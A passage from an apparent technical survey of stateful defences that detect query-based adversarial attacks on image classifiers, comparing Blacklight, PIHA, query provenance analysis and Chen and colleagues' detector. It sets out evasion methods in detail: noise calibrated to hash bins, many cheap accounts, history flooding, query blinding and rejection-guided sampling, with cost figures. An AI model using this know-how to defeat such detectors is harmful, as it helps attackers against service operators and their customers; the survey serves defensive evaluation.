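| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 611 | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 1,221 | 90% |
| 50% | 1,527 | 44% |
| 40% | 1,832 | 6% |
| 20% | 2,442 | under one in a million |

Unrelated photographs rarely have many hashes in common, which keeps false positives low. But if the attacker moves every pixel value by 13 levels, roughly the limit ε = 0.05, each value has a 27% chance of changing bin. Only about five of the 3,053 hashes are likely to stay the same, and a match needs 26, so a finished adversarial example that uses the whole limit on every pixel would not match the original photograph.

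Blacklight therefore depends on each query differing only slightly from the last, which is probably why random noise was enough for DPAttack to evade it.

### Blacklight's own tests

Blacklight's designers published results in 2022 for eight attacks on four image collections. They used 1,000 pictures from each collection (500 for ImageNet), with a randomly chosen target label and up to 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded, even though the attacker kept sending more. The table shows five of the ImageNet results. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches without estimating slopes.

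| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Average queries to first detection | Share of queries flagged | Success with Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope attack, scores visible | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| Slope attack, label only | 20% | 63,492 | 2 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% | 0% |
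| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% | 0% |

Blacklight takes longer to detect the Boundary Attack because the attack approaches the original photograph slowly. On the three collections of smaller images, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the attack's queries, but the attack still failed. A longer run of a million queries also failed on all four collections.

The designers then tested attackers who knew about the defence, including an oracle attacker who knew everything except the salts. This attacker can guarantee a new hash for a window by changing one of its values by a full bin of 50 levels, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm spread these changes as thinly as it could over the image. The changed queries avoided detection, but none of the three attacks tested this way succeeded within 100,000 queries, because the changes were so large that the classifier's answers no longer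 helped the search.

The quantisation salt matters to this result. Without it, an attacker can send pairs of nearly identical queries and see which pairs collide to work out where the bins begin. The attacker can then alter the hashes by making small changes to pixel values near a bin's edge. Attackers who did this succeeded on up to 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the salt switched off and on none with it switched on.

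Two further tests simulated attacks more efficient than any that existed. In the first, the designers cut real attack sequences down to 50 evenly spaced queries, and Blacklight detected four of the five attacks every time and the Boundary Attack 89% of the time. With 10 queries, detection fell to 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only slope attack. In the second, they gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the gradient after each query. One attack needed 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight always detected it. The other needed 3.1, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time. These simulated attackers did not try to disguise their queries, so the results give little evidence about attacks that are both short and noisy.

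Blacklight's designers also tested an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes after Blacklight's next periodic clearing of its query history. HopSkipJump, the fastest of the five attacks in this test, needed 1,121 queries and 1,092 resets on CIFAR-10, which would take about three years at one reset a day.

The three-year delay comes almost entirely from the number of queries. HopSkipJump made barely more than one query per reset, so an attack that needs 39 queries, DPAttack's median on ImageNet, would take at most 39 days at one query a day. The delay also applies to each picture separately. Queries about unrelated pictures rarely collide, so a patient attacker could work on thousands at once and have all the results by the end of the same delay.

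None of these tests included an attacker who uses the rejections to adjust the search. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced such attacks. For each of four stateful defences, including Blacklight, at least one of these attacks had a 99% success rate. The 0% figures from 2022 are therefore accurate for the attacks of that time, but they don't show that Blacklight is secure.

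### PIHA and query provenance analysis

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) proposed a feature extractor based on the visible structure of a picture instead of exact pixel values. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only the hue of each pixel. It then adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, which turns a 224-by-224 picture into a 32-by-32 grid of sums, and records which sums are larger than their neighbours. Faint noise tends to cancel out within a block, so two noisy copies of a picture should still produce similar features.

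PIHA's features use only hue, which grey images lack. In *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) could not get good results from these features on the grey digits of MNIST, so they used Blacklight's features instead.

Li and colleagues' own proposal changes how the defence uses the comparisons. Blacklight and PIHA look for a single earlier query that resembles the new one closely enough. An attacker who keeps every pair of queries just below the threshold escapes, however many moderately similar queries they send. Query provenance analysis looks at the whole family of queries:

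1. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low. Over time, an attack grows into a large tree, while most honest queries stay unconnected.
2. It adds up the similarities along all the links in each tree. Many moderate similarities can then produce a high score.
3. A statistical test picks out trees with unusually high scores.
4. A neural network trained on the shapes of attack trees and honest ones makes the final decision, but only for trees with more than 15 queries.

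The neural network is there to prevent false alarms. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing it raised the false positive rate from 0% to an average of 5.3%.

Li and colleagues compared the three defences on mixed traffic in which 1% of queries came from an attack. On average, Blacklight flagged 71% of the attack queries, PIHA 77% and provenance analysis 96%. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. Against SurFree on ImageNet, for example, Blacklight flagged 5% of queries and PIHA 6%, while provenance analysis flagged 99%.

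Blacklight's designers had reported 97.6% for the same attack and collection. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues accepted any wrong label, while Blacklight's designers required a chosen one. When any wrong label counted, SurFree needed an average of 645 queries instead of 8,783, and may have finished before its steps became small enough for Blacklight to match its queries. If so, a stateful defence tested only against targeted attacks can look much stronger than it is.

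Provenance analysis also resisted the attack that learns from rejections far better than the other two did. However, that attack was designed to stay below a threshold on individual pairs, and Li and colleagues did not test one designed to keep the trees small. Their defence also takes more queries to detect an attack, 20 on average compared with about five for the others, which gives a short attack such as DPAttack more chance to finish first.

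The slower reaction also helps an attacker who waits. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker can send about 20 queries a day with daily resets, so an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days. At that rate, 39 queries would take two days.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

All of these defences have a threshold, and a looser one catches more attack queries but also more honest ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to establish how good the compromise can be. They assume that the feature extractor roughly preserves distances, so that for any two images

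K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

with constants K_L and K_U. The attacker adds random noise δ with standard deviation β to each of the d pixel values of a stored image. The argument has three steps:

1. The detector flags the noisy copy only if its features lie within τ of the original's. By the left-hand inequality, this requires ‖δ‖ ≤ τ / K_L.
2. By the right-hand inequality, the detector always flags two honest images closer together than τ / K_U. If honest images are M apart on average, a false positive rate of α_fp limits the threshold to τ ≤ K_U · M / (1 − α_fp).
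3. Together, these give a ceiling on the detection rate:

α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) ).

This probability, which Hooda and colleagues write with gamma functions, is the chance that the noise is shorter than a certain length. Allowing fewer false positives reduces that length, which lowers the ceiling. The ceiling also falls when the noise is stronger and rises when honest users' images lie further apart.

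The bound gets the direction of the trade-off right, but it is too loose to limit a real detector. On CIFAR-10, noise with β = 0.05 has a length of about 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.8. Chen and colleagues' measurements imply that M is above 5, and K_U / K_L is at least 1, so the ceiling is practically 100%. Noise this strong stopped all five attacks in a *Blacklight* test, even without a detector. The false positive rate has little effect on the ceiling, since raising it from 0.1% to 1% lengthens the permitted noise by less than 1%.

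A simpler model in the same paper is more informative. Here the detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values equal those of an earlier one. In the best case for the defender, the original values lie exactly in the middle of their bins. The noisy copy then matches only if none of its d values moves by more than half a bin, which has a probability of

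(2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is measured in bin widths. With 3,072 values, this is 99.8% at β = 0.1 but only 7% at β = 0.15, so a small increase in noise is enough to defeat the detector. (The formula in the paper uses the chance that every value leaves its bin, although one is enough to avoid a match. It is still a valid bound, but for an image of this size it is always close to 100%.)

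Hooda and colleagues also found that Blacklight and PIHA detected more noisy queries only by producing more false positives, which they measured on up to a million images. On ImageNet, both defences did much worse once β exceeded 0.01. Stronger noise also makes each step of the attack less effective, because a slope estimated from widely scattered points is less accurate.

The Blacklight paper reports the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 for attacks allowed to make changes three times as large as usual. Lowering the threshold from the normal 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the detection rate for HopSkipJump attacks from 55% to 80%, but it also raised the false positive rate from about zero to 0.74%.

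Such curves hold only for the attacks used to draw them. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that measuring the trade-off reliably requires a properly adaptive attacker. A detection rate measured with plain random noise probably overstates how often the detector would catch an attacker who chooses noise to evade it.

### Honest traffic that looks like an attack

Video is the most obvious source of false alarms, because consecutive frames are often nearly identical. A customer who submits every frame from a fixed security camera sends much the same run of queries as an attacker. At 25 frames a second, two seconds of video supply the 50 similar images that Chen and colleagues' detector needs. They measured their false positive rate of 0.1% only on CIFAR-10, a collection of separate photographs, so it doesn't cover video.

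Blacklight's designers did test similar images:

| Honest queries | False positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| One million ImageNet photographs | 0.37% |
| Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 search words | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% ("fly") to 1.01% ("snail") |
| About 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

These rates are low for such similar material, mainly because Blacklight uses exact hashes. An ordinary perceptual hash, designed to recognise altered copies of a picture, flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. Exact hashes also make Blacklight easier to evade with noise.

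However, the designers removed exact duplicates before testing, including 33,227 video frames and about 1,000 Flickr photographs per search word. Blacklight would flag all of these, since identical images have identical fingerprints. Counting them would raise the false-positive rate to about 7% for video and nearly 2% for Flickr. Real services receive many duplicates, such as a popular picture uploaded by thousands of people, and these count as collisions when all accounts share one history. An operator could avoid most of this harm by returning the stored answer to an exact duplicate, which gives an attacker no new information.

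Even a low false-positive rate affects many people on a large platform. *Blacklight* cites a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook, so a rate of 0.37% would mean 1.1 million rejected images a day. Rejecting an image may be tolerable if the customer can send a different photograph, but banning an account for each collision would not be.

A defence can reduce false alarms on video by checking the classifier's outputs as well as the images. An attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each query based on earlier outputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* uses this difference in a second check on queries that look alike.

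## Attackers with many accounts

A detector that compares new queries with old ones needs a rule about whose old queries to use. Chen and colleagues' detector compares each image only with earlier images from the same account, so an attacker can prevent similar images from being compared by sending them from different accounts. The remaining protection depends on how hard it is to get more accounts.

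### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one person or machine poses as many users. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied the problem in peer-to-peer systems, where many computers share work without a central server. These systems guard against faulty machines by giving the same job to several machines. The safeguard fails if one attacker poses as several of those machines.

Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination. Suppose a network requires every member to solve a puzzle that takes a computer a minute. One machine can't solve a hundred puzzles in that minute, so it can't pass as a hundred members. But the test works only if nobody's computer is much faster than the rest and everyone gets the puzzle at the same time. If members are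 tested one after another, a single machine can pass every test.

The operator of an image service, however, issues the accounts and can act as the central authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by such an authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. It adds that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice this requires a manual or in-person check, which is costly and slow for a large system, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

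Papers on stateful defences sometimes cite this result for claims it doesn't support. *Blacklight* cites Douceur's paper among "measurement studies" showing that attackers commonly use many accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the claim that Sybil accounts make the cost of multiple accounts minimal. A theorem about systems with no central authority can't establish either point, and the cost of an account on a commercial service has to be determined empirically.

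### Bans or a shared history

Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker may open any number of accounts but assume that each one costs something, so they measure their detector's strength by how many accounts an attacker loses per adversarial example. *Blacklight* assumes that attackers already hold many accounts and internet addresses and can switch to another after a ban. It therefore keeps one query history for all users and rejects queries instead of banning accounts.

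A comparison by Feng and colleagues shows that the choice of history and the choice of response are separate. IIoT-SDA detects malicious software on industrial devices.

| Defence | History | Response to a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | Per account | Ban the account |
| IIoT-SDA | Per account | Reject the query |
| Blacklight | Global | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Global | Reject the query |

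None of the four combines a global history with bans, probably because a customer could then be banned after a stranger sent a similar picture.

*Blacklight* reports a test of Chen and colleagues' detector against attackers who continue after every detection. Five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, and the detector flagged less than 2% of their queries. That rate is less damaging than it seems, because the detector starts afresh after each detection and so can never flag more than one query in 51, or 1.96%. For a defence that bans accounts, the number of bans matters more than the share of queries flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries, of which the detector flagged 1.7%, which implies about 16 lost accounts for each success. Whether the defence failed therefore depends on the price of 16 accounts.

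### How many accounts an attack uses up

If all of an attack's n queries resemble each other, and the detector compares each with its k nearest neighbours, the attacker loses about n/(k + 1) accounts. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming*, state this as an upper limit on the number of detections D:

D ≤ ⌊n / (k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In their tests, as in Chen and colleagues', clearing the history stands in for the attacker's move to a new account.

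Dividing the actual number of detections by n/(k + 1) shows how well an attack hides its queries. The table gives this ratio for attacks on Chen and colleagues' detector, with k = 50.

| Attack | Queries | n/51 | Detections | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-only slope attack | 325,200 | 6,376 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 289 | 288 | 100% |
| Slope attack with strong brightness changes | 24,500 | 480 | 481 | 100% |
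| Hybrid surrogate attack | 8,192 | 161 | 82 | 51% |
| Slope attack disguised by a neural network | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 37% |

Two of the counts slightly exceed the limit because they are rounded averages. Disguising queries doesn't help the first three attacks, so the only way to carry them out with fewer accounts is to use fewer queries. The neural-network disguise lets an account last for about 138 queries instead of 51.

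These figures cover only successful attempts, and the disguised attack succeeded 76% of the time. If a failed attempt used as many accounts as a successful one, an attacker would need about 128 accounts per adversarial example. The number could be far higher, because Chen and colleagues let attempts run to 200,000 queries. At the same rate of detection, an attacker who reached that limit and still failed would lose over 1,400 accounts.

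Zheng and colleagues found much the same result for adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a classifier do another job for free. Here the attacker searches for a fixed border pattern that, placed around pictures of skin lesions, makes an ImageNet classifier sort them by diagnosis. In one test the search took 51,480 queries and triggered 980 detections, 97% of the maximum. Starting from a pattern computed on a surrogate cut this to 4,680 queries and 78 detections, though the resulting pattern was a little less accurate. One pattern works for any number of pictures, so even 980 accounts might be worth buying.

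An attacker who knows k can avoid bans by switching to a new account after every 50 queries. The Boundary Attack then takes 295 accounts instead of 288, but the attacker can reuse all of them once the operator has deleted the old queries.

Using the same accounts immediately for other pictures is harder than it looks. Because the detector averages over 50 neighbours, unrelated images in an account with a longer history fill whatever places the similar ones leave free. Feng and colleagues give the detection threshold as 1.44. Suppose that near-copies lie almost on top of each other and unrelated images lie √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, the distance that the encoder's training aims for. With 28 near-copies and 22 unrelated images, the average is

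(28 × 0 + 22 × 3.16) / 50 ≈ 1.39,

which is already below the threshold. An account with a mixed history can therefore carry only about 28 similar queries per picture. The Boundary Attack would need 526 accounts on these terms, but they could serve for one unrelated picture after another without a ban.

### The 2023 re-test

Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against Chen and colleagues' detector and counted the accounts each one used. Square succeeded on 98% of images, and the other five succeeded on all of them. QEBA, one of the six, is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random noise from a smaller set of patterns.

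| Attack | Output seen | Goal | Queries | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Chosen label | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | Label | Chosen label | 948 | 19 |
| Slope attack | Scores | Chosen label | 861 | 18 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Any wrong label | 680 | 14 |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong label | 146 | 3 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 67 | 2 |

The detector had not become weaker since 2019. Dividing the number of queries by 51 and rounding up gives the number of accounts for five of the attacks, and one too few for the slope attack. The account numbers differ because the attacks use different numbers of queries, and much of that difference comes from changes in the threat model.

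The number of queries the slope attack needed fell from 325,200 to 861, mainly because the 2023 attacker could see scores and didn't have to estimate each one from 50 noisy copies of an image. Chen and colleagues also tried using two copies instead of 50 and disguising them with slight changes in brightness. This took 13,500 queries and 264 accounts, but the success rate fell to 55%.

The Boundary Attack used labels in both years, yet it fell from 14,720 queries to 680. Chen and colleagues required a chosen label and capped the change to every pixel value at 0.05. Feng and colleagues accepted any wrong label and applied the limit of 0.05 to an ℓ2 distance scaled by the size of the image, which lets some pixels change by more if others change by less. *Blacklight* provides a point in between, with a chosen label and the scaled ℓ2 distance, where the median was 2,076 queries. By this rough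 comparison, the looser distance accounts for a factor of about seven and the easier goal for a factor of three. (The other two figures are averages, and the networks differed.)

HopSkipJump is the fairest comparison with the 2019 Boundary Attack result, because in both cases the attacker saw only labels and had to make the model output a chosen one. The number of accounts fell from 288 with the Boundary Attack to 21 with HopSkipJump, a factor of about 14. If the distance measure explains a factor of seven, the better algorithm explains only a factor of two.

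Feng and colleagues argue that even if accounts became expensive, the detector would offer little protection, since attacks can finish with two or three accounts. They are right about an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Their counts include a preliminary test, which uses one account and about 50 queries to find out whether the service bans accounts and keeps separate histories. Without it, the Square attack would need about 17 queries and would never trigger a detection. But an attacker who needs a particular label, such as "allowed" from a filter with many categories, still loses around 20 accounts per picture. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the stricter distance limit of 2019.

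An operator could respond by lowering k, so that each account can make fewer queries undetected, but Feng and colleagues conclude that a much smaller k would produce too many false alarms.

### The 2019 cost estimates with a hundred accounts

Chen and colleagues' best-known estimates, that one adversarial example takes over a year or costs about $1,500, apply to an attacker with a single account. That attacker has to make the detector discard old queries 97 times, each time by waiting 100 hours or sending 10,000 unrelated images. An attacker with 98 accounts can switch accounts each time instead.

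The attacker then no longer has to wait, and at the rate limit of 1,800 queries a minute, the attack's 13,400 queries take about seven and a half minutes instead of 404 days. Even ten accounts would reduce the wait to about 40 days, because the attacker could use all ten before having to pause.

In money, with a price of c per query and a per account, the two strategies cost

- one account: c × (13,400 + 97 × 10,000)
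- 98 accounts: c × 13,400 + 98 × a

At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the first costs $1,475 and the second costs $20 plus the price of the accounts. Flushing the history costs $15 each time, so opening a new account is cheaper if it costs less than about $15.

| Price of an account | Cost of the attack with 98 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| $0.26 | $46 |
| $1 | $118 |
| $5 | $510 |
| $15 | $1,490 |

The least realistic assumption in the 2019 estimates is that the attacker knows when each detection is coming. Extra accounts also remove the need for this knowledge, because the attacker can let the operator close 97 of them at the same total cost.

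Zheng and colleagues repeat the flushing calculation for the reprogramming attack that triggered the fewest detections (73, on a different target network) and get a cost of about $1,000, which they suggest would significantly reduce the chance of an attack. With 74 accounts, however, the 4,680 queries would cost $7, so deterrence would again depend on the price of accounts.

### What accounts cost in 2025 and 2026

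A phone number is one of the barriers that Chen and colleagues had in mind. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the prices that vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 online platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, 98 verifications cost about $25. At the Japanese price they cost $483, and the whole attack would still cost about a third of the 2019 estimate.

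These prices cover only verification, not the full cost of a working account on an image service. Google's Cloud Vision also requires new users to set up billing, so an attacker would need payment cards as well as phone numbers, and the index does not include card prices. An attacker could spend a good deal on cards before reaching the break-even point of $15, but an operator who checked identity documents or demanded a deposit could raise the cost of an account above that.

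In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude to train their own models. It said that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account across the 24,000, so many of the accounts must have made well over the 50 queries that Chen and colleagues' detector allows.

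Both pieces of evidence make it hard to defend the assumption that an ordinary sign-up process will limit an attacker to a handful of accounts, and a hundred now looks like a modest number. However, neither involves adversarial images, and companies copying a valuable language model can spend far more than someone who wants one picture to pass a filter.

### The costs of a global history

A global query history removes the benefit of extra accounts, because a query can match a similar one from any account. It also has drawbacks, some of which affect honest customers.

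The first is false alarms between strangers. Suppose any two unrelated honest images have a small chance p of matching. If an empty history fills up with M images, each new image meets M/2 stored ones on average, so the false positive rate over the whole period is about

p × M / 2.

Feng and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million small photographs. If the detector compared each photograph with all the earlier ones, p is about four in a billion. A service that received ten million such images between resets would wrongly reject about 2% of them. If each account had a separate history, the false positive rate for a customer who sent 1,000 images would be about one in 500,000. These estimates are rough because real pictures don't match independently of each other, but they suggest that a test on a million images underestimates the false positive rate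 of a busier service.

Resetting the history more often reduces false alarms but helps a patient attacker. By the same formula, hourly resets would produce 24 times fewer false alarms than daily ones, but an attacker who sends one query per reset could finish a 39-query attack in 39 hours instead of 39 days. An attacker can use more accounts instead of waiting if the history is kept per account, but not if it is global, where the time between resets becomes the main limit.

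Storage is a smaller problem. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,600 bytes, for each image, so ten million images take 16 GB. Chen and colleagues' encoder needs 512 bytes per image. They estimated in 2019 that a customer who sent the maximum number of queries for 100 hours would cost the operator $0.14 a month in storage.

A limit on storage does make flooding possible, which *Blacklight* does not discuss. Blacklight clears its history on a schedule, but if the store fills up early, the operator has to delete old queries, stop recording new ones or reset ahead of time. All three help the attacker. Replacing the contents of a store that holds the last million queries would cost $1,500 at Google's 2019 price. One account at the rate limit would need more than nine hours, while 100 accounts could do it in under six minutes. An attack with 39 queries would cost up to $58,500 if the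 attacker replaced the store's contents for each query. That is too much for one picture, but the attacker could work on many unrelated pictures between replacements. With a thousand pictures, the cost falls to about $59 each. On a busy service, honest traffic would replace the old queries at no cost to the attacker. Zheng and colleagues, whose tests assume that the history never fills up, name this as the main limitation of their work.

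An attacker could also use flooding against other customers. Blacklight rejects the second of two similar images, so somebody could submit a rival shop's product photographs each day just after the reset, and the service would then reject the shop's own requests. Covering 100,000 photographs would cost $150 a day. Returning the stored answer to exact duplicates would not prevent this if the attacker altered each picture slightly. The second sender also learns from the rejection that somebody else has recently submitted nearly the same picture, which could matter if the pictures are medical scans or confidential documents. Keeping a separate history for each account avoids both problems, because one customer's queries don't affect another customer's results.

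### Different answers for each account

Research on model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers to many queries, offers another way to handle Sybil accounts. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) protects encoders, networks that turn an image into a long list of numbers from which customers build their own classifiers. It adds more noise to an account's answers as the account's queries cover a wider range of images. To stop an attacker from dividing that range among several accounts, it also transforms each account's numbers in a different secret way, for example by shuffling their order. An honest customer with one account hardly notices, because every answer is transformed in the same way.

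An attacker with two accounts has to send some of the same images from both to learn how one account's outputs map to the other's. Dubiński and colleagues set aside 10,000 queries per account for this, then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the stolen encoders. Without the defence, an attacker with 50,000 queries got a classifier with 65.2% accuracy. With the defence, accuracy was 35.7% for one account, 39.6% for two accounts with 50,000 queries each, and 26.6% for six accounts sharing 100,000 queries. An honest customer's accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%.

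Dubiński and colleagues report that a thief with ten accounts obtained no usable data. The thief had a fixed total of 100,000 queries, so each account had 10,000 and used them all on matching. A thief with more queries would have some left over, so the result shows that each extra account uses up a fixed number of queries, not that large numbers of accounts are useless.

The method doesn't carry over easily to an image classifier. A customer can work with shuffled numbers as long as the shuffling never changes, but the label "dog" has to mean the same thing in every account. An operator could distort the scores differently for each account, which might make it harder to combine slope measurements from several accounts. But the label would still show which side of the boundary an image is on, which is all the information that attacks such as HopSkipJump and SurFree need.

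## What accepted and rejected queries reveal about a defence's secrets

A service with a stateful defence can accept a query, reject it or close the account, and an attacker can learn from that response as well as from the labels. The response depends on what the operator keeps secret about how the defence compares queries. In Chen and colleagues' detector, the secret is the encoder, the network that determines which images count as similar. In Blacklight, it is two salts, one added to the pixel values and one mixed into the hashes. Either secret could serve as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense if the operator can replace it easily and attackers can't extract it through queries.

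### The hidden encoder

Chen and colleagues built their encoder by training a three-layer network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, replacing its last layer and training it further on pairs of images. Repeating this takes much less computation than retraining a keyed classifier, and the defended classifier stays the same. But the operator loses the query history, because a new encoder's outputs aren't comparable with the stored ones.

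It is less clear that a new encoder would be a new secret. The training method is public, and two encoders trained on similar pictures for the same purpose will probably agree on whether most pairs of images are similar. An attacker could train their own encoder and design queries to fool it, much as they would use a surrogate classifier in a transfer attack. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a way to improve their strongest attack but leave it to future work.

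They argue that extracting the encoder through queries would be very slow, because the service never returns an image's encoding or compares two images on request. An attacker can open an account, send 51 images and see whether the operator closes the account, but those 51 queries reveal at most one bit of information.

### How much a closed account gives away

An attacker can learn more by noting which query closes the account. If each query after the first 50 has a chance p of triggering a detection, the number N of further queries until the ban follows a geometric distribution:

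P(N = n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · p.

The information in N is its entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value:

H(N) = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p.

An account lasts 50 + 1/p queries on average. Dividing the entropy by this number gives the information per query, which is highest when p is about 1/18. At that value,

H(N) = log₂ 18 + 17 · log₂(18/17) ≈ 4.17 + 1.40 ≈ 5.6 bits,

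and the account lasts 68 queries. The attacker learns 0.082 bits per query, about four times as much as from the 51-image test.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stealing the encoder would take thousands of fake accounts, since training a surrogate usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. If 10,000 bits were enough, the attacker would need about 1,800 accounts. That is less prohibitive than it seemed in 2019. Vendors charged an average of $0.26 for an American phone verification in 2025, so 1,800 would cost under $500. The attacker could then use the stolen encoder for any number of images.

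An attacker who maximises the information gained per query learns 5.6 bits from each account. If accounts are harder to get than queries, the attacker can instead choose images with a 1-in-1,000 chance of detection and learn 11.4 bits from an account that lasts 1,050 queries. However, choosing images with a specific chance of detection requires some knowledge of the encoder, so a real attacker would learn more slowly than the formula implies.

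An operator can reduce the leak by waiting before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. Chen and colleagues propose two schedules. In one, the operator closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two (64, 128, 256 and so on). In the other, each closing point is 10% higher than the last, starting at 50 queries. The table assumes that no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, about a million. Its last column shows how many accounts Chen and colleagues' most effective attack would use up.

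| When the operator closes the account | Most that one account can reveal | Learned with p = 1/18 | Accounts per adversarial example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 20 bits | 5.6 bits | 97 |
| At the next power of two | 4.4 bits | 1.1 bits | about 49 |
| At the next 10% step | 6.7 bits | 2.9 bits | 88 |

Waiting for a power of two leaks the least, but it lets an attacker who isn't interested in the encoder send up to twice as many queries from each account. The 10% schedule halves the leak and allows few extra queries, so it looks like the better choice.

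### Disguising queries without knowing the encoder

The most effective attack in these tests didn't try to learn the encoder. Chen and colleagues call the method query blinding, after blind signatures, a cryptographic technique for getting a document signed without showing its contents to the signer. To find out how the service would label an image x, the attacker sends an altered copy x′ that the detector shouldn't recognise. The copy has to keep the label of the original, so that

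f(x′) ≈ f(x).

Adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, but a person sees the same picture, only slightly brighter. Chen and colleagues tried eight such changes as disguises, including rotation, cropping and added noise. They also trained a neural network to produce disguises, rewarding it for keeping the label and for making two disguised copies of the same image differ. They trained it using a substitute classifier, which had learned from a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, so they needed neither the target's weights nor the encoder.

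The table gives results for the label-only slope attack. The last column shows results for a simpler detector that compares pixels directly and has no secret encoder. Mild disguises move an image by 2.32 on average, and strong ones by 5.10.

| Disguise | Success rate | Detections with the encoder | Detections with pixel distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise, mild | 1% | 308 | 308 |
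| Brightness, mild | 55% | 264 | 263 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 481 | 60 |
| Contrast, strong | 37% | 375 | 85 |
| Learned by a neural network | 76% | 97 | 12 |

The learned disguise triggered eight times as many detections when the detector used the encoder as when it used pixel distance. Most of this gap probably comes from what the encoder had learned to recognise, which included changes in brightness, rather than from its secrecy. The attacker had trained the disguise to increase pixel distance, but strong brightness changes, which nobody had optimised against either detector, show the same eightfold difference. None of these attackers had access to the encoder, so the tests don't show how much worse the detector would perform if the encoder leaked.

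Blinding worked less well with the Boundary Attack. Brightness changes reduced its success rate from 100% to 2%, because the altered answers distorted its estimate of the boundary's shape and it shortened its steps too early. With the learned disguise, it succeeded on 61% of images and triggered 240 detections, compared with 288 for the undisguised attack.

### What Blacklight's salts hide

Blacklight's salts are closer to a proper key, because the operator can easily replace them and the one-way hash conceals them. *Blacklight* claims that even an attacker who knows the algorithm can't optimise changes to an image to disrupt its fingerprint.

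The salts hide which images will collide. Without salts, an attacker could compute two images' fingerprints offline and count the matching hashes. But the salts don't hide how different two images have to be to avoid colliding, because that depends mainly on the width of the bins, the length of the windows and the matching threshold, all of which are published.

The effect is easy to calculate for CIFAR-10. If an attacker raises every pixel value by one level out of 255, the chance of a match is still as high as 95%. If they raise every value by two levels, each value has a 12/255 chance of changing bin, so the share of windows that keep their hash is

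(1 − 12/255)²⁰ ≈ 38%,

and the chance of a match falls to about 3%. The result is nearly the same for every salt, since a salt moves the edges of the bins without changing their width.

An attack has to get useful answers from the classifier without matching any of the thousands of stored queries. The Blacklight tests of 2022 suggested that no attack could do this, but the attackers in those tests chose the strength of their noise in advance and didn't adjust it when the detector rejected a query.

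### Using rejections to set the distance

Feng and colleagues designed oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), an attack strategy that makes this adjustment. The detector is the "oracle", since the attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too close to an earlier one. The attacker uses the rejections to estimate how different queries need to be from each other, runs an ordinary attack with that much variation, and replaces queries that the detector still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know the encoder or the salt, or even whether a defence is running.

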